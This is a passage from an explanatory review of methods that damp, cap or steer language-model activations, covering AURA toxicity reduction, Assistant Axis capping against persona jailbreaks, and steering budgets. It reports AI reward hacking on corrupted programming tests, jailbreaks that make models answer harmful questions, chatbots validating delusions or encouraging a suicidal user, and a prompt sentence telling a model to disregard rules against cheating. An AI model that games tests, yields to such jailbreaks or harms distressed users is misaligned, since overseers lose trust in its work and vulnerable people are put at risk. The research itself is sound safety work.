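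Guo and colleagues tested two sizes of Ouro and the Huginn model described earlier on three benchmarks. MATH-500 and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most sensible ending to a short passage. They examined Ouro's fifth pass, one more than it normally runs, and Huginn's twentieth. Finite-step failures occurred in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and their share of the harmful updates ranged from 1.4 percent for Huginn on HellaSwag to 49.2 percent for the smaller Ouro on MATH-500. In the other harmful updates, the initial direction did not raise support either, so there is little reason to expect a shorter step to help.

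Using only the slope in their approximation, Guo and colleagues correctly predicted whether the full step would help or harm in 64 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the combination. When they also used the curvature, they were right at least 97 percent of the time in every combination.

They then shortened the failed steps to a quarter of their length. In four settings, this raised support above its starting level in 72.2 to 83.2 percent of the finite-step failures. The lowest figure, from Huginn on GSM8K, is 13 of 18 cases, and nine of those 13 gains were no larger than 0.0001.

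The percentages cover only updates that Guo and colleagues selected because their direction was good and their full effect was bad, so they don't show that a quarter step repairs most harmful updates. An operator can't make that selection without knowing the right answer. On all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the quarter step corrected 306 of the smaller Ouro's 431 finite-step failures, yet average support fell by about 0.0008. That was much better than taking the full fifth pass, which lowered it by about 0.014, but slightly worse than stopping after the fourth. Earlier in the computation, where full steps are usually useful, shortening all of them loses much of the benefit. On the second pass, the full step raised average support by 0.638 and the quarter step by only 0.305.

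Choosing a separate step size for each question worked better. With the formula above, Guo and colleagues rescued 406 of the 431 failures and raised average support across all the questions. However, calculating A and Q requires the reference answer. Signals available without it, such as the size of the update or the change in the model's output, were poor substitutes. None had a rank correlation with the actual gain stronger than 0.285, where 1 would be a perfect match.

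Knowing when to stop would also help these models far more than knowing how far to move. Someone who used the reference answer to choose the better of the old and new states would get most of the available improvement over always taking the full step. Allowing intermediate steps as well accounted for 5.65 percent of that improvement for the smaller Ouro on MATH-500, and for less than half a percent for Huginn on GSM8K.

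Higher support for the correct option also doesn't guarantee a right answer. On 1,000 HellaSwag questions, the fifth pass lowered the smaller Ouro's average support for the correct option by 0.008, while the share of questions it answered correctly rose from 68.4 to 69.2 percent. Guo and colleagues measured every rescued state immediately, before the model ran another loop or generated any text. The next pass would start from a state that the undamped model would not have produced, and it might keep the gain, lose it or overshoot again. The Sudoku experiment did follow damped steps to final answers, and models trained without damping did worse when it was applied.

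## Scaling down and capping a model's internal activations

Most language models aren't looped, so they have no repeated step to shorten. An operator can still restrain one by changing its activations as they pass from layer to layer. The convergence theorem for damped loops doesn't apply to these methods, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. The results depend heavily on which activations the operator changes.

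### Four ways to change an activation

Each method changes a single number inside the model. The number may be the output of one neuron, which is one entry of a layer's activations, or a projection, which measures how far a whole vector h of activations extends in a chosen direction v. If v has length 1, the projection is p = v · h, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Researchers often compute v by averaging activations over examples of some behavior and subtracting the average over examples without it. Adding 4v to h raises p by 4 and doesn't change the part of h perpendicular to v.

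Suppose the number is 6 on one input and 12 on another.

| Operation | Formula | 6 becomes | 12 becomes | Inputs it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting to zero | p ← 0 | 0 | 0 | Those where p is already 0 |
| Scaling down, η = 0.5 | p ← ηp | 3 | 6 | Those where p is already 0 |
| Adding a direction, α = 4 | p ← p + α | 10 | 16 | None |
| Floor at τ = 10 | p ← max(p, τ) | 10 | 12 | Those where p is at least 10 |
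| Cap at τ = 10 | p ← min(p, τ) | 6 | 10 | Those where p is at most 10 |

Adding a direction v to a whole vector h is the update h ← h + αv. A floor uses h ← h + max(0, τ − p)v, and a cap uses h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v.

Only floors and caps leave a whole range of inputs unchanged, because they do nothing until p crosses τ. They limit the projection's final value but not how far it moves, so a floor of 10 would shift a projection of −90 by 100 units. An operator can also combine a floor with a cap, as in a method from *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) that keeps a projection between 0 and 40.

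Setting a neuron to zero is the least precise option, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared the neurons that respond most strongly to positive and to negative film reviews in GPT-2, a small early language model, and found that the two groups overlapped by more than 60 percent. But each topic tended to produce activations of a characteristic size, so they intervened on a neuron only when its activation fell within a set number of standard deviations of the average for the topic they wanted to suppress. This reduced unintended damage to other topics by up to 25 percentage points compared with silencing the whole neuron, and by 14 points in a Llama model.

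Adding a direction v to the activations h has a similar drawback, since it shifts every token by the same amount even when the unwanted behavior is absent. Newer methods make the shift conditional. *GAPS* (2026) writes the general rule as h ← h + αg(h)v, where α sets the strength of the shift and the gate g(h) lies between 0 and 1. Some methods switch the gate fully on or off, while others open it gradually as a detector's score for the unwanted behavior rises. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) tested a gradual gate on small Qwen and Gemma models. Adding the gate to steering methods consistently improved the trade-off between reducing toxic text and preserving the models' abilities.

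### Turning down the neurons that detect toxic text

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) used a well-known scaling method, AURA, which they designed to make language models produce less toxic text, such as insults and threats. They treated every neuron outside the attention steps as a detector of toxic text. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments through the model and recorded each neuron's highest activation on each comment.

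They scored each neuron by its AUROC, the probability that it responds more strongly to a randomly chosen toxic comment than to a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A neuron that ignores toxicity scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. AURA multiplies the activation of every neuron that scores above 0.5 by

η = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) = 2(1 − AUROC).

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 therefore gets η = 0.4 and keeps 40 percent of its activation. One with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90 percent, and a perfect detector would keep none. Neurons with an AUROC of 0.5 or below keep their full activation.

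AURA uses the same scale factors for every input, so it also changes how the model processes harmless text. Because the factors are fixed, an operator can multiply them into the weights once and then run the model with no extra computation. AURA is then an edit to the weights rather than a run-time intervention, though it still requires no training.

To test AURA, Suau and colleagues had models continue each of 5,000 prompts from a standard collection 25 times, and scored the toxicity of the continuations with a classifier. They measured side effects by the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each point. Lower is better on both measures. They also tried setting the most toxic neurons to zero, choosing for each model the number of neurons that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than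 2.

| Model | Toxicity: unchanged | Zeroing | AURA | Perplexity: unchanged | Zeroing | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| Llama 2 | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

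AURA cut toxicity by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 in all seven models. Human annotators also rated its text as about half as toxic, so the improvement doesn't depend on one classifier. The largest reduction, which the paper's abstract reports, was on Mistral-7B, where perplexity rose by 0.72. But zeroing gave Mistral both lower toxicity and lower perplexity than AURA did. On Llama 2, zeroing also reduced toxicity more, but it lowered the model's average score on five common-sense tests from 0.531 to 0.489, while AURA left it at 0.529. In the other five models, zeroing reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.1 at most. Suau and colleagues note that Mistral has a newer type of feedforward step, which might explain the difference.

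AURA's main advantage is that it needs no tuning. On MPT-7B, Suau and colleagues tried zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 and, separately, damping them all by the same factor. Either change raised perplexity from about 6 to more than 1,000, so the model no longer worked. By searching over both the number of neurons and the strength of the damping, they found a setting that cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. Without a search, AURA cut toxicity by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity by 0.34. Damping randomly chosen neurons barely changed toxicity, so the ranking does identify neurons that affect it.

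The ranking can only reflect ideas that appear in its examples. When Suau and colleagues gave a Falcon model instructions that encouraged toxic language, AURA still halved the toxicity on average. It failed on a few instructions, which mostly asked the model to be unethical and foolish. The researchers suggest that the Wikipedia comments didn't capture those ideas, so AURA had not damped the relevant neurons.

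### What followed AURA

Later work extends proportional damping to other kinds of model and other parts of the network. *SGM* (2025) applies the same formula to models that process images as well as text, damping only the neurons whose AUROC exceeds a chosen threshold. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) scales whole layers by the factor 1 − s × c/c_max, where s is the overall strength, c is the layer's estimated contribution to toxicity, and c_max is the largest such contribution.

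Other methods have since reduced toxicity more than AURA. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) introduced a method that learns to move activations from their usual values on toxic text toward their usual values on other text. On 1,000 prompts, it cut toxicity by a factor of up to 7.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.3 in Llama 3 8B, compared with 2.0 and 3.1 for AURA.

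There is also evidence that toxicity doesn't depend on just a few neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The paper took models that hadn't yet had this training and gave the 256 neurons most associated with toxicity the activations they would have had after it. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. AURA damps many more neurons, so the result doesn't contradict it. But silencing only the few hundred neurons most associated with toxicity probably won't reduce it as much as training does.

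### Locating a chatbot's usual character

Lu and colleagues tried to limit a chatbot's departure from its usual character, which is harder to recognize in a sentence than toxicity. A language model first learns to predict all kinds of text, including the words of many different characters. Its developers then train it to answer as one of them, a helpful assistant. A prompt or a long conversation can still make it answer as a different character.

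Lu and colleagues looked for this character in the activations of three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, they took these steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and prepared five prompts for each that told the model to play it.
2. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also gave 1,200 answers as itself, with a neutral prompt or none.
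3. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded the answers that didn't play it.
4. They averaged the residual stream over the words of the remaining answers to get vectors for the roles, and did the same for the model's answers as itself.
5. At every layer, they subtracted the average vector of the fully played roles from the vector for the model as itself.

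They called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high projection on it means the model is in its usual character. A separate analysis of how the roles differ, which left out the answers the model gave as itself, gave a similar direction, with ghosts and bards at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other.

In simulated conversations, the projection stayed fairly high while the model helped with code and dropped when a user described emotional distress or pressed the model about its own awareness. Harmful answers to the next request were more likely when the projection was low, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. Models told to play an angel were about as far from the assistant as models told to play a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, which is related to harm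 but is not the same thing.

### A floor under the projection

To keep a model in character, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. At each chosen layer, it applies the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 6, then min(6 − 10, 0) is −4, and subtracting −4v raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 12, then min(12 − 10, 0) is 0, and nothing changes. So despite its name, the rule sets a floor.

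Lu and colleagues tried setting the threshold at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections in their collection of responses. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between preventing harmful answers and preserving the models' abilities. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, perhaps because later layers can lower the projection again. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 in Qwen and 56 to 71 in Llama, starting about 70 percent of the way up each model. They did not report capping for Gemma.

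The AI company Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, explains in its summary why the team preferred capping to steering the model toward the assistant all the time. Constant steering might damage the model's abilities, while capping acts only when activations leave their normal range. Capping may act somewhat more often than this suggests. Lu and colleagues report that the 25th percentile, which serves as the floor, is close to the average projection of the assistant's own answers. If so, many ordinary answers must also fall below the floor, and capping changes them.

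### Jailbreaks, benchmarks and replayed conversations

The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks, each of which told the model to adopt a character likely to comply and then asked a harmful question. Without any intervention, 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the jailbreaks succeeded, depending on the model. The same kind of question asked without the character succeeded 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time.

Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 percent, while Anthropic's summary gives a figure of roughly 50 percent. Both figures are relative to the original rate. If 80 percent of jailbreaks succeeded before capping, a 60 percent reduction would leave 32 percent and a 50 percent reduction would leave 40 percent. Either would be a large improvement, but the model would still produce harmful responses far more often than it does without a jailbreak.

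To check for side effects, they ran four benchmarks:

- IFEval, with 541 problems on following instructions
- MMLU Pro, with a sample of 1,400 questions on general knowledge
- GSM8K, with a sample of 1,000 mathematics problems
- EQ-Bench, with 171 problems on emotional intelligence

The best settings did not reduce performance, and some settings slightly improved it. But none of these benchmarks tests role-play or fiction writing, the harmless uses that a floor on this axis seems most likely to affect. Small differences in the scores also mean little, because using different software alone lowered scores by 2 to 3 percent in related experiments by Lu and colleagues.

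The researchers chose the thresholds and layers by comparing results on these jailbreaks and benchmarks. When many settings are compared, the best one usually scores highest partly by luck, so capping might do somewhat worse on new jailbreaks, especially ones that don't rely on a character.

A language model judged which answers were harmful, and it agreed with a human on 91.6 percent of 200 samples. Its errors are too few to explain a fall of this size unless the intervention changes the kind of error the judge makes. That could happen if harmful answers become blander. In an earlier experiment with constant steering toward the assistant, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play the leader of a trafficking ring and asked how it identified targets. The unsteered model answered in character. The steered model's answer reads like ordinary recruitment advice but still discusses how to identify vulnerable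 people. A judge could easily pass an answer like this, so part of the fall might come from harmful answers that are only harder to recognize.

Lu and colleagues also replayed four conversations that had gone wrong, this time with capping, and kept the user's messages the same. In one, a user came to believe they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned their family was worried. Uncapped Qwen told the user they were not losing touch with reality, while capped Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behavior. In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user who expressed suicidal thoughts. With capping, it treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. In a third, capped Qwen still agreed to play a broker of insider information but refused the unethical requests or redirected them to legal alternatives.

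Keeping the user's messages fixed makes the two versions easy to compare, but a real user would have replied differently to the capped model's answers. Each user was played by a person or another language model. Four conversations are also too few to estimate how often capping would help. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none of their models was at the frontier or trained to reason at length, and that they switched off Qwen's thinking mode.

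Other researchers have since used the released Qwen cap. *Social Priors* (2026) applied it to versions of the model whose beliefs about AI users differed because of further training. Capping left those beliefs in place, and the difference in how much money the versions would hand over in a trust experiment grew from 1.77 to 2.26. The cap returns a model toward its usual character, but it doesn't undo everything that training has changed. The cap's effect may also depend on language, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the axis varies between languages.

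### Capping against reward hacking

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used a true cap, which lowers projections that are too high, to reduce reward hacking. Reward hacking occurs when a model meets the measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a model writing code might recognize a test's inputs and return the expected answers without solving the problem.

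The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests. A correct program fails these tests, so a model can pass only by cheating. It can instead be honest and submit a correct program that fails. The original problems, with working tests, showed whether an intervention damaged the model's programming ability.

Meek and colleagues studied one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B. A language model labeled sentences in Qwen's reasoning as hacking or as declining to hack. Using 24 transcripts, the researchers computed how the activations in each group differed from those in the rest of the reasoning. They then subtracted the difference for declining from the difference for hacking, which gave a direction that points toward hacking. Short spikes in the activations' projection onto this direction predicted hacking better than the average projection did.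 This is a reason to cap the projection, since a cap removes the spikes and leaves lower values alone.

They applied the cap at layer 35 to every token of the model's reasoning and ran 30 tasks twice for each setting. The table also includes steering along the same direction, steering along a direction they trained to favor honest completions, and a prompt that told the model not to hack. The floor in the last row uses a different direction, taken from reasoning in which the model cited that prompt's rules. All figures are percentages.

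| Setting | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Did neither | Solved original problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27 | 60 | 13 | 75 |
| Cap at 0 | 10 | 67 | 23 | 75 |
| Cap at −4 | 5 | 78 | 17 | 77 |
| Cap at −8 | 3 | 72 | 25 | 77 |
| Cap at −12 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 72 |
| Cap at −16 | 0 | 85 | 15 | 73 |
| Steering, α = −4 | 2 | 88 | 10 | 70 |
| Steering, trained direction, α = 16 | 0 | 92 | 8 | 82 |
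| Prompt against hacking | 2 | 78 | 20 | 77 |
| Floor at 16.5 | 10 | 58 | 32 | 73 |

Lower caps affect more of the model's reasoning and reduced hacking further. A cap at −12 eliminated hacking in these runs, although with only 60 runs the true rate could be about 4 percent. Only some of the prevented hacks became honest submissions, which rose by 15 percentage points. Runs that ended in neither a hack nor an honest submission, including those where the model never submitted anything, rose by 12. An unfinished task is usually better than a fake solution, but it still leaves work for someone to do.

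The cap had no clear effect on the model's ability to solve the original problems. But the 90 percent confidence interval for the unmodified model's score is 65 to 83 percent, so the test could easily miss a loss of a few points.

The intervention may make the model more honest, but it may also make the model readier to finish, which could account for some of the rise in honest submissions. A model often declines to hack just before it gives up and submits its work. Meek and colleagues found that pushing activations away from hacking also pushes them toward a pattern that appears when the model is about to act.

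Capping and steering also reduced hacking outside programming. Meek and colleagues used 91 written tasks in which a model could exploit a flawed measure of quality to choose new thresholds, then tested the methods on 309 similar tasks. The unmodified model hacked 42 percent of the time. Their strongest cap, along a direction they had retrained for this purpose, reduced hacking to 18 percent but raised degenerate answers from 4 to 8 percent. Steering along a retrained direction reduced hacking to 6 percent, with 11 percent of answers degenerate.

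Capping was therefore not clearly better than simpler methods in either setting. Steering did at least as well, and on the programming tasks so did the prompt, which doesn't require access to the model's activations. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile. When they added a sentence to the task telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that it should disregard any rule against this, most of the prompt's benefit disappeared. They did not test the capped model with the same sentence, so we don't know whether capping would keep more of its benefit.

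## Whether a limit on the internal change limits the change in behaviour

Engineers who steer a model often limit how far they move its activations. But the length of a change is a poor guide to its effect, because later layers respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others. A model that behaves acceptably with its ordinary activations may therefore behave differently after even a small change to them.

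### How a small change reverses an answer

Suppose the dosing model is about to choose between 250 and 300, and its last step computes a score for each. The gap between the scores is w · h, where h is the activation vector and w is a readout vector from the model's weights. Suppose also that h has length 100, w has length 2, and the gap is 3 in favor of 250. The model then gives 250 about 20 times the probability of 300.

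An operator now adds a vector δ of length 2, only 2 percent of the length of h. If δ points in the opposite direction to w, it changes the gap by −(2 × 2) = −4. The gap goes from 3 to −1, and the model gives 300 nearly three times the probability of 250. Such a small change can reverse the choice because h is almost perpendicular to w, so very little of h's length contributes to the gap.

Limiting the length of δ does limit the change in the gap, which can't exceed the length of w times the length of δ. Any δ shorter than 1.5 therefore leaves the preference for 250 in place. The safe length shrinks with the gap, so if the gap were only 0.2, the safe length would be 0.1. Later layers may also amplify a change made at an earlier one, so the operator would need a bound on that amplification too.

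Tests with random noise can be falsely reassuring. In a vector of 4,096 entries, which is common in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a random δ of length 2 typically moves the gap by about 0.06. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar contrast in real models. Across 109 steering interventions, a learned direction shifted the probability of the target behavior by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random directions of the same length shifted it by about 0.1. Side effects also varied with depth. Raj steered one behavior and measured the others, always using a change equal to 20 percent of the activations' typical length. The average side effect was 3.6 points at one depth and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six.

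The size of the internal change still matters for general damage to the model. In Raj's experiments, larger changes were associated with worse prediction of ordinary text (rank correlation 0.82). *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) limits the change to 20 percent of the activations' typical length, because that was the largest change that preserved task performance in every model it steered. But the steering was meant to shift the models' moral judgments, so the limit still allows large changes in behaviour.

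Some methods instead keep the activation's length fixed and only rotate it. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) argue in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that this restricts the wrong quantity. They trained classifiers to recognize truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven models. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance. Fixing the length therefore leaves the part that carries the concept free to change. It also doesn't reliably protect fluency. Under strong steering, letting the length grow by 20 percent cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed results on the target tasks by no more than about 2.5 points.

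A better measure of size would treat changes in some directions as more disruptive than changes in others. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) estimates this disruption from how a model's activations ordinarily vary, then looks for the least disruptive change that still achieves a chosen amount of steering. This should reduce side effects, but the disruption is still estimated from activations, so behavior has to be tested separately.

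### A budget for lost abilities

An operator can also skip the internal measure and limit the damage that shows up in tests. Raj did this for a standard form of steering, in these steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers that do and don't show a behavior, and average the differences between their activations to get a direction.
2. Find the layer where adding or subtracting that direction changes the behavior most.
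3. At that layer, try coefficients α from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and measure the change in accuracy on three protected benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag.
4. Reject any α that might cost more than the budget. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval must stay within the budget on all three benchmarks.
5. Choose the remaining α with the largest intended effect, or zero if no other value qualifies, and freeze it.
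6. Test the frozen setting on new questions. It survives if the behavior still clearly changes as intended and all three benchmarks stay within the budget.

The experiment covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), refusal, hallucination and acceptance of correction. Raj steered each behavior up and down in each model, which gives 56 cases per budget.

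| Budget | Cases with a nonzero α | Survived on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The intended effect carried over to new questions, averaging 12.4 points there and 12.5 on the questions used for selection. Settings failed mainly because they reduced the model's ability. With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behavior, but only nine kept all three benchmarks within the limit.

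Some of those failures may be statistical, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering turns 2.5 percent of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and the same number from wrong to right. Accuracy doesn't change, but the confidence interval for the change extends about a point below zero, so a harmless setting could easily fail a 1-point budget. An operator who wants a strict budget needs much larger tests.

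The budget offered less protection on tests that it didn't include. When Raj ran the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the budget. However, the test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 cases individually showed a clear drop. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63 percent.

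Steering that worked in multiple-choice tests could also fail in free text. On true-or-false style questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, hallucination steering moved the models the intended way in seven of eight conditions. Raj then had the models write full answers to 24 prompts, and another language model scored the answers for hallucination from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering, whether against hallucination or toward it. The difference is small and nobody checked the scores against human judgments, but there is no sign of the reduction an operator would expect from the multiple-choice results.

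### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé's study of overrefusal, which found that steered models became easier to jailbreak, also provides terms for what a budget should protect. An intervention is specific if it changes only the intended behavior, and Goyal and Daumé distinguish three ways to check this:

- **General specificity** means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
- **Control specificity** means that closely related behavior survives. A model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
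- **Robust specificity** means that this related behavior also survives under changed conditions, such as when a user tries to get around the refusals.

Raj's budget covers part of the first kind. In a survey of 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks, Goyal and Daumé found that most checked general specificity, two at least partly checked control specificity, and none checked robust specificity.

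They then tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. To protect ordinary refusals, they included refusals of harmful requests in the examples that defined the steering direction, and they chose the α that gave the largest difference between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. The table gives the range of safety scores across the five methods. A score of 1 would mean that an automated judge found no harm in the answers.

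| Model | Ordinary harmful requests: unsteered | Change with steering | Changed conditions: unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

On ordinary harmful requests, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Under changed conditions, the score fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. One of the five methods removes from the steering direction whatever it shares with the direction for genuine refusals. This method had milder effects than most in the smaller models, but it still lowered the score by 0.25 in Llama 8B.

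Goyal and Daumé looked for the reason in Qwen's activations. Under changed conditions, the activations for harmful requests were much closer to those for harmless ones, so a push toward answering harmless requests affected both. An operator could add such harmful requests to the tuning examples, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not help against new ones.

The same problem can arise without refusals or hostile users. In a second experiment, the researchers steered models to trust a supplied text over their own memory, which would help if the nurse pasted in a drug label newer than the model's training data. The steered models followed the text more often and could still answer from memory when there was no text. But they were also more likely to take answers from irrelevant or misleading text, which in the nurse's case could be a note about a different drug.

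### An English cap in 30 other languages

A limit can also fail for ordinary users whom its designers didn't include in their tests. The floor that activation capping uses to keep a chatbot in its usual character came from English responses. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* checked where that floor falls for other languages in Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the original capping experiments.

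For each of 31 languages, the paper averaged the model's activations while it answered 50 questions as itself. It projected these averages onto the English axis at the eight layers where the cap operates, and subtracted the English threshold. Only the English average was above the threshold, and languages with less text on the web tended to fall further below it. Capping would therefore alter the model's ordinary behaviour in the other 30 languages, even without a jailbreak or drift in character, and the largest corrections would tend to be in languages such as Swahili and Burmese.

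The paper measured geometry and didn't run the cap in these languages, so it doesn't show whether capped answers would be worse, safer or much the same. It compares averages, so it also can't show how often individual words would trigger the cap. No native speaker checked the machine-translated prompts, although a translation problem would have to affect all 30 languages to explain the result.

The same paper has evidence that the English direction is still useful in other languages. The axis extracted separately for each language often pointed a different way from the English one. Their cosine similarity, which would be 1 for identical directions, ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Yet steering the model toward its usual character along the English axis reduced harmful answers in nine languages nearly as much as steering along each language's own axis. The two differed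 significantly at only one of the strengths tested, by 1.8 percentage points. An operator might therefore be able to keep the English direction and set a new threshold for each language, which would be much less work than starting again.

### Models that recover partway through

A fixed change can also have different effects within a single answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models toward topics unrelated to the question, adding the same vector at every token. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying down, then switched, after an admission of a mistake, to a mostly sound explanation of probability.

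Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8 percent the last attempt was better than the first. In the four smaller models, the last attempt was better in less than 1 percent of steered answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The method counts only restarts that the model announces, so it would miss an unannounced return to the subject.

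The model doesn't need to detect the added vector to do this. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model, which restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, more often than the steered model did. The irrelevant text was evidently enough to prompt a restart. They also had the steered model continue from either its own correction or an equally long on-topic passage that it had written without steering. The continuations scored 54.5 out of 100 after the correction, 30.4 after the other passage and 8.7 with no preceding text. So the correction helped the model stay on the subject more than its on-topic content alone would explain.

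A model that recovers from steering toward irrelevant answers might also recover from steering that protects people. McKenzie and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. If it happens, a safety test that scores only the first few sentences would miss the later reversal. Their steering made answers visibly irrelevant, while steering toward caution may leave no visible mistake in the text. The restart rate was also low without encouragement, at 7.4 percent, but rose to 31.7 percent when a prompt told the model to get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off topic.

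### Steering only when a probe predicts an error

Conditional steering may avoid some of these side effects. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, proposed a version called MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention). In MERA, abstention means leaving the activations unchanged, and the model still answers.

MERA uses a probe that estimates from the activations h how likely the model is to be wrong. It looks for the shortest vector δ that brings this estimate down to a threshold τ:

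minimize ‖δ‖² subject to p̂(h + δ) ≤ τ,

where p̂ is the probe's estimate. With a linear probe, the answer is a simple formula. If the probe computes a score w · h and τ is on the same scale, then

δ = −max(0, w · h − τ) w / ‖w‖².

Suppose w has length 2 and τ is 3. A score of 5 is too high by 2, so MERA moves the activation a distance of 1 against w, which lowers the score to 3. A score of 2 is already low enough, so MERA leaves the activation unchanged. This works like a cap on the probe's score. Hedström and colleagues mainly add a way to calibrate when and how much to steer, and they leave the model alone if they find no correction they can make with confidence.

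The MERA paper states that the method provably either improves performance or does nothing. A guarantee from calibration assumes that future inputs resemble the calibration examples, and it covers only the measure of performance used there. For a single answer, the formula ensures only that the probe's estimate of the error falls. If the probe responds to a symptom of the error, MERA could remove the symptom and leave the answer wrong, and the failure would be hidden.

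Experiments on medical questions suggest this concern is realistic. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that a probe could recognize many of a model's errors, but steering didn't correct them. In three conditions, steering changed between 38 and 56 percent of the answers to 1,273 questions. Yet no method reliably raised accuracy, and the bluntest lowered it by 12.1 points. The same code could steer refusals, so a programming error probably doesn't explain the failure. Unlike MERA, these methods used fixed directions and strengths, but the result shows that detecting an error is a separate problem from finding a direction that corrects it.

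Using a probe to decide when to steer seems to help. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models toward admitting that they didn't know an answer, and compared steering only when a probe fired with steering every time. When both did equal harm elsewhere, steering with the probe raised these admissions on uncertain errors by 29 points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 for steering every time.

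Later work also suggests where MERA is weaker. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) reports that MERA is notably more accurate than several earlier methods, but notes that it mainly suits tasks with known right answers and that MERA's tests didn't measure whether open-ended text stayed plausible. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* compared MERA with a gradual gate for reducing toxic text. MERA consistently improved the steering method it built on, but in most settings the model lost more general knowledge with MERA than with the gate for the same reduction in toxicity.

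### Barriers in activation space

MERA's formula relies on a flat boundary between good and bad activations. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a curved one and uses control barrier functions, a technique robotics engineers use to keep a machine within a safe region. The method, BarrierSteer, trains a small network b on activations from safe and unsafe answers, so that b(h) is zero or more when the network classifies the activation h as safe and negative otherwise.

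As the model writes, the activation at the chosen layer moves from one token to the next. If the new activation h falls outside the safe region, BarrierSteer replaces the move with the closest move u that satisfies

∇b(h) · u + k b(h) ≥ 0.

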